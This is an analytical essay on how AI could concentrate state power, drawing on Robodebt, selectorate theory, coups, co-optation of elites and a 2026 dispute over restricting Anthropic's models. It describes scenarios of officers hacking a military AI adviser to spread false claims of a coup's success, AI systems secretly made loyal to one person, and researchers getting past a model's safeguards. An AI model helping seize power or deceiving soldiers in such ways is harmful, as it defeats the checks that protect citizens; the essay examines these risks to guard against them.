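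Some information doesn't exist until somebody makes a choice. A nurse may not know how much pay a shorter commute is worth until she has to choose between two job offers. AI can predict many such choices from past ones, which works well for tomorrow's demand for bread but less well for a product that nobody has seen yet. The predictions would also become outdated if officials relied on them so heavily that people stopped making the choices.

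A third difficulty is deciding what to aim for. A health service may be able to treat either a thousand children or five thousand pensioners, and even perfect forecasts of both results wouldn't settle which to choose. Pournaras and colleagues point out that there is no established science of what a government should optimise. They also argue that people who deliberate come up with solutions that nobody had at the start, so a planner who skips deliberation will miss some of those solutions.

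Governments have tried computer planning on a small scale. *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (Tagiew, 2020) traces the idea to a Soviet proposal of 1962 and to Project Cybersyn, which Chile ran from 1971 to 1973. Cybersyn linked state factories by telex to a computer in Santiago. It was most useful during a truckers' strike in October 1972, when officials relied on people at each end of the telex lines to report where goods and working trucks were.

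All this counts heavily against planners who abolish markets, but much less against experts who leave markets alone and read the prices, as central banks do. Even the committee in *AI 2027* keeps private companies and investors. The harder question is how such a committee would discover its own mistakes.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency ran a badly flawed scheme, known to Australians as Robodebt, for more than three years from 2016. The amount of a benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals. A computer divided the yearly total by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked for an explanation. People who didn't answer, or couldn't find payslips from years before, got a bill.

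Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The system would divide the yearly total of A$26,000 by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight, and so wrongly record A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Casual workers and students, whose incomes vary most, were the most likely to get false debts. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, and the new system could start that many in a week.

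Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging had no basis in the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled the same way. The agency kept averaging and did not appeal, which would have made the ruling public. It stopped only in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. In 2021 a judge of that court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission, which heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debts, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

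Robodebt's software only did simple division, and any leading model of 2026 could spot the flaw from a one-paragraph description. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well AI would do the calculations, but better evidence about how the people in charge behave. They had promised savings, they shifted the burden of proof onto people with little money and old records, and they ignored people who told them the scheme was illegal. A better model would not have helped unless someone had been willing to act on its answer.

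### Officials who can refuse

Some of the warnings came from inside the agency. Colleen Taylor, who checked debts there, wrote to the head of the department in 2017 to explain what was wrong. Nobody had designed her job as a safeguard, but she understood the cases and thought the agency was taking money it had no right to.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucracies need human officials who can be held accountable. A democratic government has to be able to trace each decision to somebody who can answer for it. This accountability works because officials care about their pay, their careers and staying out of prison, so the threat of punishment restrains them. A software system has nothing comparable to lose. If an agency blames its AI for a decision that no official was responsible for checking, it has created what they call an ethics sink, where responsibility disappears.

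Officials also read the same vague rule differently, depending on whether they are strict, kind or mostly want to clear the queue, and together they catch errors that any one of them alone would miss. Suppose an unlawful order reaches *n* officials and each has an independent chance *p* of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 500 officials and a 1% chance each, that is over 99%, but it stays near 1% if a single model does the work of all 500.

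The comparison makes human officials look better than they are. Officials' chances of objecting aren't independent, since they all fear the same boss, and an objection achieves little when the boss ignores it, as Taylor found. Engineers could also train a model to object far more often than 1% of the time, or an agency could give the same cases to models from different makers. But somebody would have to decide what the models should object to, and be willing to listen. An official's freedom to refuse can also do harm, for instance when a clerk quietly blocks a lawful reform. Schmitz and Bryson accept that an administration that carries out new laws faster is also less able to resist extreme ones. They advise keeping a named human responsible for every decision, making sure that the people who work with a system can check it, and leaving AI out where it would damage either aim. They also warn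 that suppliers can go bankrupt, lose interest or use a government's dependence for blackmail.

### What governments use AI for now

So far, most AI in government helps officials with paperwork. The British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and they reported saving 26 minutes a day on average. The business department evaluated its own trial and found no solid evidence that staff had become more productive. Both trials used models that are now two years old, and a system that can work alone for days would save more time.

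Checking an AI's output remains a problem however fast the AI works. In 2025 an engineer wrote an AI tool to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica reported in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) that the tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and valued some contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million. The engineer said that nobody should simply run the code and follow its output.

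Albania went furthest, at least in appearance, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an avatar of a woman in traditional costume, as minister for artificial intelligence on 11 September 2025. The European Union's foreign policy institute describes Diella as the first AI system in any country's cabinet, responsible for overseeing public procurement (EUISS, 2025). A week later, Diella told parliament that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

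*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Diella started as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website, and technically remained one. An IT expert told Shehu in February that there was no public evidence of a system that made decisions by itself. Other people may write Diella's speeches. Rama had promised tenders that were "100% incorruptible", but an AI that never takes bribes doesn't help much if the people who buy and run it take them. In December 2025 an anti-corruption court put senior officials of the agency that runs the system under house arrest or other restrictions, over suspected irregularities in tenders. *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026) reported that the investigation was still going on at Diella's first anniversary.

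*Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Vizion Plus, 2026) reports that Rama presented a new procurement system on 17 November 2026. His speech, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, shows that work on building it was only about to start. Diella is to assemble each company's papers from more than 40 public registers and supervise technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids, but people will still make the decisions. Rama also said that the share of procedures without open competition had fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If those figures are right, Albania made nearly all of that progress with ordinary rules and software, before Diella became a minister.

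Albania's plan for parliament may matter more. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* describes 83 AI assistants, due by the end of 2026, that will brief individual members on sessions they missed and suggest replies in debates. The governing Socialists hold 83 of the 140 seats. If all their members get advice from the government's own system, they will find it harder to notice when the government is wrong.

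### Which tasks suit them

Experts and AI do best where people agree on the goal and can soon see whether a decision achieved it, as in managing a city's debt or keeping inflation near a target that parliament has set. Bail decisions in New York come close, because a judge has to predict whether a defendant will fail to return to court. Using a simulation on past cases, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated that an algorithm could have cut the number of defendants jailed by up to 42% with no increase in crime. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that when Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, releases rose only slightly and then fell back, because judges often overruled the scores. Good predictions improve government only if officials use them, although officials should still overrule some of them.

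The evidence is also fairly good for work that somebody can easily check, such as drafting, searching records or picking out suspicious bids for an investigator. It is poor for running an economy without markets, for emergencies unlike anything in the records, and for decisions that take away a person's income unless a human who can reverse them hears the appeal. No study shows that experts are better at choosing goals. An Albanian minister could use AI to find that three bids for a road came from the same computer, but the district's residents know more about whether they need the road more than a clinic, and they may not agree.

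## Why do rulers need so many people today, and what would AI change?

A minister who learns from an AI system that a district needs a clinic more than a road may still build the road, because the minister needs the road builder's support but not the patients'. Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain when leaders can make such choices and stay in office. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) set out the mathematics in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* and turned it into a book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, a year later. They assume that every leader wants to stay in office, since a leader who loses office can't achieve much else.

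### Clinics or cash

The selectorate, *S*, consists of those among a country's *N* residents who have a formal or practical part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, consists of the members of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. In a modern democracy the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine how large the coalition has to be. In a one-party state the selectorate might be the party's members, and the coalition might be a few dozen generals, ministers and police chiefs.

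Leaders can reward supporters in two ways. Public goods, such as honest courts or national defence, benefit all *N* residents. Private goods, such as a monopoly on importing cars or permission to take bribes, go only to the coalition. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, write the leader's budget constraint as

*pg* + *Wz* ≤ *R*

Here *R* is the government's revenue, *g* is the amount of public goods, *p* is the price of one unit of them, and *z* is the private reward each coalition member gets. The leader keeps what is left. A clinic costs the same however large the coalition is, but the total cost of private rewards rises with each added member.

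Suppose a leader has $1 billion a year to spend, and that spending all of it on clinics would be worth $2,000 a year to every resident. If the leader needs a million supporters, the money would come to only $1,000 each in cash, so they would prefer the clinics. If the leader needs only a hundred, each could get $10 million, and they would prefer the cash. With 500,000 supporters, the cash and the clinics would be worth the same to each of them. In a country of 20 million people, the clinics would be worth $40 billion in total, 40 times as much as the cash, but almost all of that would go to people whose support the leader doesn't need. A kind leader would face the same trade-off as a cruel one, though a kind leader might pay for some clinics out of their own share.

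### Why insiders stay loyal

A rival for the leader's job can promise the leader's supporters the whole billion. They may still refuse, because they don't know whether the rival would keep them on afterwards. Once in office, the rival needs only *W* people and can pick them from all of *S*, so a supporter who changes sides has about a *W*/*S* chance of a lasting place. With 100 places and 10 million candidates, that chance is one in 100,000, so the supporter would get one large payment and almost certainly nothing after it.

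The current leader can therefore pay much less than the rival offers. Let *d* be the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. If the leader pays only in cash and supporters care only about money, the condition that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive for keeping them loyal reduces to

share of revenue the leader must pay out = (1 − *d*) / (1 − *d* × *W*/*S*)

Setting *d* = 0.5 makes people very impatient but keeps the arithmetic easy. With a hundred supporters and a selectorate of 10 million, the leader has to pay out half the budget each year, or $5 million per supporter. To a loyal supporter, this year's payment is worth $5 million, next year's is worth $2.5 million today, the one after that $1.25 million, and so on. These add up to $10 million, the same as the rival's single payment. More patient supporters would stay for less, only $1 million a year at *d* = 0.9, because they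 care more about future payments, which only the current leader can guarantee.

A supporter who deserted a leader could still use public clinics under the next one, so providing clinics doesn't secure this kind of loyalty. A leader who depends on public goods has to match what any rival could provide, which means spending the whole budget.

Leaders therefore want a small coalition and a large selectorate. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, leaders would most like an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections. Anyone might get a place in the coalition, but very few do, and those few know the leader could easily replace them. Everyone outside the coalition would like it to be larger. Its members want a small selectorate, but whether they want a larger coalition depends on its current size. In a tiny royal court, courtiers lose from expansion because each newcomer takes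 a share of the rewards. Past a certain size, they gain from further expansion because the king has to work harder for their support.

### What AI does to the two numbers

Suppose AI lets the leader rule with a hundred supporters instead of a million, while the selectorate stays at 10 million. This could happen if machines did the skilled part of every senior job, so that almost any loyal adult could serve as a minister or general. The leader would close the clinics, pay the hundred supporters $5 million each and keep $500 million.

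AI might also shrink the selectorate. Perhaps only 200 people could effectively help or oppose the leader, because they run the data centres, command the drones or own the power stations. A deserter would then have an even chance of a lasting place under the rival. To match that, the leader would have to pay each supporter about $6.7 million.

| | Coalition *W* | Selectorate *S* | Each supporter gets | The leader keeps |
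|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 million | 10 million | Clinics worth $2,000 | Nothing |
| AI shrinks the coalition | 100 | 10 million | $5 million | $500 million |
| AI shrinks the selectorate too | 100 | 200 | About $6.7 million | About $333 million |

The public loses its clinics in both cases, and the insiders' gain in the second comes entirely from the leader's share. A rise of a third is modest for people who control the only useful means of power. The model probably understates their position, because it treats supporters as interchangeable. The only person able to shut off the drones might demand far more than an equal share. Two hundred people who know one another can also plot more easily than 10 million strangers.

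The model also assumes that the leader never drops a supporter. But Stalin and Mao purged theirs, and Fidel Castro removed or replaced six of his first 21 ministers by the end of 1960. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, works out what happens if insiders are as unsure of their place under the current leader as under a rival. In an example with 10,000 residents and a coalition of 300, a leader whose insiders feel safe keeps about a fifth of the revenue. If they don't feel safe, the leader must match the rival's best offer and keeps nothing. A general who expects to be replaced by drones in three years has a similar reason to ask for more now, so supporters could be most expensive just before the ruler stops needing them.

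### How well the theory fits the evidence

The 2003 book tested the theory on dozens of outcomes, from economic growth to literacy. Its estimates of *W* and *S* came from existing ratings of political institutions and were closely correlated with democracy (0.8). An apparent effect of a large coalition could therefore have been the effect of a free press or fair courts. The book's method was meant to control for democracy, but Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that it had the same effect as leaving democracy out.

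When Clarke and Stone controlled for it properly, 33 of the 70 results they checked failed. In 28 of them, the effect of coalition size was no longer statistically significant, and in the other five it was significant in the opposite direction. Many of the remaining effects were much smaller. The book's estimate of the gain in life expectancy from the largest coalitions, nearly 13.5 years, was more than four times too high.

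Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests. After controlling for other elements of democracy, they found that coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, later built an improved measure, which generally explained government policy better than eight common ratings of political systems. These defences come from the people who invented the theory, so they deserve some caution. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* makes the more basic objection that many autocracies have no working rules for replacing a leader, so it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the coalition.

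The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect more strongly than its size. It also comes entirely from states that needed people to fight, keep records and pay taxes. A government with a hundred human supporters and a million machines would be very different from any of them.

### Soldiers

Soldiers can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do, and each soldier can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limits how much harm a government can do to soldiers and to the families and towns they come from.

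This protection could fail without machines replacing the whole army. Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could stop the rest of the army from intervening. In mature democracies, soldiers stay loyal partly because they expect other soldiers to do the same. In one of the report's scenarios, a group of officers undermines that expectation by hacking the AI system that advises the armed forces and having it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The soldiers then don't resist because none of them wants to be the only one.

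Replacing guards and soldiers might also become cheap. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough 2025 estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price, a thousand robots on duty around the clock would cost less than $9 million a year. Making robots capable of the work would first take a good deal of technical progress.

### Officials

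Colleen Taylor's letter about Robodebt shows that one objection may achieve little, but a ruler with thousands of officials can't be sure that every objection will fail. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if somebody successfully controls them, don't build a following of their own or challenge a superior out of conviction. A ruler might value that even more than the savings on salaries.

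Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. A president could use cheap AI labour to check every tax return, building permit and business licence of every opposition donor, and would probably find something wrong with many of them. Each prosecution could be lawful, but the abuse would lie in the choice of targets, which is hard for a court to see when it hears one case at a time. Davidson and colleagues are most worried about AI replacing staff in bodies that exist to restrain the president, such as electoral commissions.

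### Taxpayers

In an autocracy most workers are outside the winning coalition, but the ruler still needs their taxes. Zeilberger's version of the model splits government revenue into two parts:

revenue = *R* + *N* × *r* × *φ*(*g*)

In this version, *R* is only non-tax income, such as oil money. The second part is tax revenue, which depends on the number of residents *N*, the share *r* that the state takes, and what each resident produces, *φ*(*g*). Public goods raise that output, which gives rulers a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated. Hadshar thinks automation could remove that reason.

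Kulveit and colleagues trace much of modern government to this kind of dependence. In their account, states that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers extended schooling and political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, autocracies that invested in education and became democracies about two generations later. They contrast these with the rentier state, which lives on income from a source such as oil and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich without taxing its people's work.

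Taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect, but a selfish ruler would still pay for the public goods that data centres depend on, such as a reliable electricity grid, enforceable contracts and protection from attack. Rulers would have less reason to fund schools and clinics, unless they feared unrest or simply wanted people to have them.

### Engineers

The engineers who build and run AI systems became necessary to rulers only recently, and may not stay necessary for long. Many of a company's employees now use its strongest models, sometimes with few safety restrictions, so they know what those models can do and can warn others. If AI takes over the research, the company will no longer need to give so many people access, and Davidson and colleagues think it might limit access to senior leaders. The remaining engineers would also be among the few people able to notice that somebody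 had made an AI system secretly loyal to one person.

The report describes how a company could lose this safeguard without anyone planning a coup. The company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers, and some of the engineers want the system to refuse unethical orders as well as illegal ones. Management says this would slow the work, and wins the argument. The system carries out any order that isn't clearly illegal, including some that an engineer might have resigned over.

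### Facial recognition in China

Facial recognition already lets a police force watch more people with the same staff, though no government has replaced its police with machines. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, its authorities bought more facial recognition and more of the high-resolution cameras that go with it.

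It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest also buy more cameras. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this. Some kinds of weather make protests more likely, but that effect was weaker in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. They conclude that the technology suppressed later unrest. The firms that won the contracts also developed more new software afterwards, so unrest ended up helping the facial recognition industry.

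The result covers only protests, and people who stay at home may be just as angry as before. The police still had to visit or arrest whoever the cameras identified, so the technology made them more effective without making the ruler independent of them. Surveillance may affect the winning coalition indirectly. According to Smith (2023), selectorate theory predicts that leaders who mainly fear a revolution widen their coalition, while those who mainly fear a coup shrink it. If surveillance makes revolution less likely, coups become the bigger worry and the ruler has a reason to rely on fewer people.

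Other governments use similar tools. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including licence plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a police platform in China. In both democracies and autocracies, they found many of the same features that help authoritarian practices, though they had expected large differences. These features included gaps in regulation, and human checks that failed because users didn't follow the rules. The six cases were chosen partly because they were well documented, so they can't show how common these failures are. But they suggest that a democracy could build much of what a few people would need to rule before anyone tries to use it that way.

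### Would rulers just depend on someone else?

A ruler who replaced soldiers and clerks with AI would still need chips, models and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise how much AI could reduce the state's dependence on its citizens, but the state might then depend instead on its suppliers, who are few and hard to replace. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading AI developers to fall further, because building a frontier model is very expensive while serving one more customer costs little.

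The suppliers differ in how quickly they could hurt a ruler. A power company could stop a data centre at once, unless the centre had its own generators. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could cut off access the same day, but one that had handed over a copy could withhold only updates. A chip maker's refusal to sell would take longer to matter, because installed chips would keep working for years and a careful ruler would have stockpiled more.

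Rulers can also threaten their suppliers. If advanced AI could run a power station, a ruler who seized it would no longer need its engineers. A chip factory in another country is much harder to seize, so dependence on foreign suppliers might last longest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes using this dependence by spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and by keeping frontier AI available to many parties. No single government could then easily run an automated state against the wishes of the others, as long as they were willing to refuse to supply it.

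Rulers would still need somebody, as the objection says, but most citizens would gain less from this than from a ruler's dependence on a large army and workforce. A million soldiers have parents who need hospitals and children who need schools, so some of what they demand helps everyone. The owners of three power companies can ask for contracts, tax exemptions or seats on a committee. They might restrain the ruler quite effectively without helping anyone else. Their employees could ask for more, but only if the companies still employed many people.

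### Whom government AI should obey

Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots that engineers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without telling them which takes priority. In peacetime nobody would notice the omission. Their report recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to take part in a coup, whoever gives the order, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to seize power. Orders could pass through several officers, or require the approval of several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. The report also recommends that armed forces use AI from more than one developer and that government systems not work for the ruling party.

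In selectorate theory's terms, these rules make the winning coalition larger again. If an order to the drone fleet requires seven signatures, the president needs the support of seven people who could otherwise have been left out. Seven is far fewer than the thousands of soldiers the drones replaced, so it matters a great deal who the seven are and whether the president can dismiss them.

Obedience to the law is also hard to define in the cases that matter most. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a supreme court may each claim that the law is on their side, and a president with good AI advisers could produce a persuasive legal argument for almost anything. Armed forces now build AI systems to follow instructions and leave questions of legality to human operators. Commanders may not want a machine that can refuse an order in a war, when a mistaken refusal could get people killed. One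 compromise would be to let such systems defend against a foreign attack immediately, but require a court's confirmation before they act against people inside the country.

A ruler could try to remove the rules later, but Davidson and colleagues argue that some are hard to remove alone, because a government can't change its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement. The government can still pressure the company, so this protection is stronger if several suppliers insist on the same terms.

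The people who are supposed to check the ruler need good AI that the government doesn't control. Like 80,000 Hours, Davidson and colleagues want legislatures and auditors to have access even to capabilities that are too dangerous for the public, and the same reasoning applies to courts and the press. A judge might need AI to examine, in one night, an emergency decree with a thousand pages of AI-written justification, and a newspaper might need it to find out whether tax inspectors were visiting only the opposition's donors. Even with this help, a judge who found the decree unlawful could stop the drones enforcing it only if their makers had trained them to treat the ruling as binding.

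## How could existing elites be kept on side, and would the bargain last?

Generals, judges, investors and the makers of AI systems can all obstruct a ruler who still needs them. Threats alone are risky, because these people might turn the soldiers or the software against the ruler. Rulers therefore usually offer them something too, which may be a real share of power or only the appearance of one.

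### Real and apparent power

The American sociologist Philip Selznick drew this distinction in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and help a poor farming region. The agency needed local allies, so it let the state agricultural colleges run its farm programme. The colleges were close to the Farm Bureau, a lobby of better-off farmers, and they defended the agency against its enemies. But the colleges also changed the agency, which gave up its plan to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs, and its farm staff worked against another federal agency that helped poor tenants.

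Selznick called this informal co-optation, in which an organisation quietly shares real power with a group strong enough to threaten it. In formal co-optation, the organisation gives people a public role but no control. The TVA did this too, with local farmers' associations. Their members helped run its fertiliser programme and shared responsibility for it, but officials still made the important decisions.

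One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the new members can change a decision that the ruler cares about. The executives of Apex, the company in the Project Fortress story, clearly could, but a citizens' panel that comments on an AI system's rules and cannot read the system's logs probably couldn't. Formal co-optation requires the ruler to give up much less, but a general with ten thousand troops is unlikely to accept it.

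### What dictators offer

Many dictators have parliaments, although they could rule by decree. Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski offer an explanation in *Cooperation, Cooptation, and Rebellion under Dictatorships* (2006). In their model, a dictator needs other people to cooperate and not rebel. Some will settle for jobs, contracts or bribes. Others want different policies, which are easier to negotiate in a parliament, where the dictator chooses whom to admit and members can make demands without looking like rebels.

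Jordan shows how this can work. The Muslim Brotherhood won 22 of the 80 seats in the 1989 election, and in January 1991 King Hussein gave it five ministries, including education. The king kept control of the army and could dismiss the cabinet, which lasted only until June.

Gandhi and Przeworski's main result is that dictators concede more when they need more cooperation and face a stronger opposition. Data on dictatorships since 1946 broadly fit this. In a paper a year later, they found that rulers with fewer institutions such as parliaments than their circumstances called for tended to lose power sooner. However, rulers choose their own institutions, so it is hard to separate the effect of a parliament from the effect of the conditions that led to it.

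If the result is right, the reverse also holds. A ruler needs less cooperation when machines do the work, and has less reason to fear rebellion when machines do the policing. The parliament might continue to meet, but its members would get less in return for their support.

Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, explains the survival of autocracies by legitimation and repression as well as co-optation. According to Gerschewski's later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, rulers use legitimation to control ordinary citizens, repression to stop the opposition from organising, and co-optation to win over rivals within the elite. AI may help with legitimation and repression sooner than with co-optation. Persuasive AI could make a government more popular, and cameras already help the police to prevent protests, but a general who wants the ruler's job remains dangerous.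 Surveillance could also reduce the need for co-optation, because a ruler who could read all the generals' messages might pay them less.

### A promise nobody can enforce

Suppose a company's owner controls the software that runs a country's military drones and can shut it down. The business earns her $10 million a year. The ruler wants the source code and the master keys, and offers her $30 million on signing and $15 million a year after that. Once she hands over the code and keys, she can no longer stop the drones.

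Let *q* be the chance each year that the ruler discards her, after which she gets nothing, and let *d* again be the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. With *s* = *d*(1 − *q*), the deal in millions of dollars is worth

30 + 15 × *s*/(1 − *s*)

At *d* = 0.9, keeping the business is worth $100 million. If she trusts the ruler completely, the deal is worth $165 million. If she thinks there is a 10% chance each year that the ruler will discard her, the deal is worth $94 million, and at 50% it is worth $42 million. She should refuse if she thinks the yearly risk is above about one in twelve.

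Before the handover, a ruler who cheats her loses the drones. Afterwards, a ruler who cheats her saves $15 million a year and loses only the trust of other people the ruler wants to win over. The need for their trust gives her some protection while there are many such people, but that protection fades as the ruler needs fewer of them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The ruler may sincerely intend to pay, and both sides might gain from the deal, but nobody can hold the ruler to it later.

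She could ask for more money up front. At a 50% risk, the signing payment would have to be about $88 million, and she would have to put it somewhere the ruler couldn't seize it. She could also keep one of the keys. Either would make the deal safer for her and less attractive to the ruler.

Competition could still push her into a bad bargain. If a rival company offers the ruler similar software, her own business might earn only $3 million a year, making it worth $30 million. The deal, worth $42 million at a 50% risk, would then be better. Both owners might keep their independence if they refused together, but each has a reason to sign first.

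Russia's richest businessmen were in a similar position. Several had helped finance Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996 and had acquired large stakes in state companies. After Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, it was widely reported that they could keep their fortunes if they stayed out of politics. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the richest of them, funded opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003, and a state company later acquired his oil firm's main production unit. It is disputed whether he or the Kremlin broke the bargain, but only the Kremlin had the power to punish the other side for breaking it.

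Councils and parliaments can help elites protect themselves. Carles Boix and Milan Svolik (2013), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, argue that regular meetings let a ruler's allies see whether the ruler is keeping to the agreement, which prevents coups over misunderstandings. They add that such institutions work only while the allies could credibly rebel. The drone company's owner sells this power to rebel.

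### Washington and the AI companies

In the United States, the government and the leading AI companies now bargain over a similar exchange of permission for cooperation. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that in mid-October the government had still not published the resulting framework for new AI models, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments.

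The process began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. Developers and officials would choose those partners together. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

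A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export.

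The government had a real security case. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept the public from using Fable 5 in the same way. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of those safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on concerns that military intelligence services in China and Russia could misuse advanced models. If the danger was as great as Sacks said, an attack could have come before the government had proof.

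Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot to gain from the result. It also accepted that safeguards nobody can get round are probably impossible. The two sides therefore partly disagreed about how much risk is acceptable, which no law specified.

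The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had added a safeguard against Amazon's method. It also promised officials earlier access to important models, staff to work with government testers, advance copies of its threat reports and a large allocation of computing power. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right in a letter to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the letter gave no criteria for doing so.

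Anthropic resembles the drone company's owner in one way, since the other side could enforce Anthropic's promises and withdraw the permission it had granted. But Anthropic still controls its models and can go to court, where it is already fighting the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

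On 26 June, OpenAI gave its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners. The government had requested this limit without issuing a formal order, and in July officials agreed to a general release. Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article for the Center for American Progress, that the treatment of Anthropic worked as a threat to everyone else. OpenAI may also have shared the officials' worries, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" when he announced it.

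The extent of the government's control is disputed. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story based on two unnamed sources, reported in July that the administration had begun deciding which companies got the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration gives approvals. But Lutnick had earlier written of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

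In June the government was clearly the stronger side, largely because it had other suppliers. Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. The companies were also divided. Amazon, whose researchers found the way past the safeguards, invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. A government that depended on a single developer could not have switched off that developer's best model so casually.

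The companies also gained some influence. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. If officials adopt it, the companies will have written part of their own regulation, much as the agricultural colleges shaped the TVA. That could be sensible, since they know the most about the problem, but officials would need enough expertise of their own to notice if the scale favoured the companies.

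A government could also reward supporters with early access to the best models. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee access before an election and refusing the other's, which would be hard to detect under unpublished rules. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions on a model, with public disclosure and court review. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable to the June order, because the order creates a government test for dangerous abilities, which any workable compulsory system would need. A published test and a right of appeal would also ease the commitment problem, since a company could then hold officials to their side of the bargain.

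### The danger from insiders

Rulers have good reason to worry about the people they co-opt. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik examined how 303 dictators since the Second World War lost power by unconstitutional means.

| How they lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
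| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

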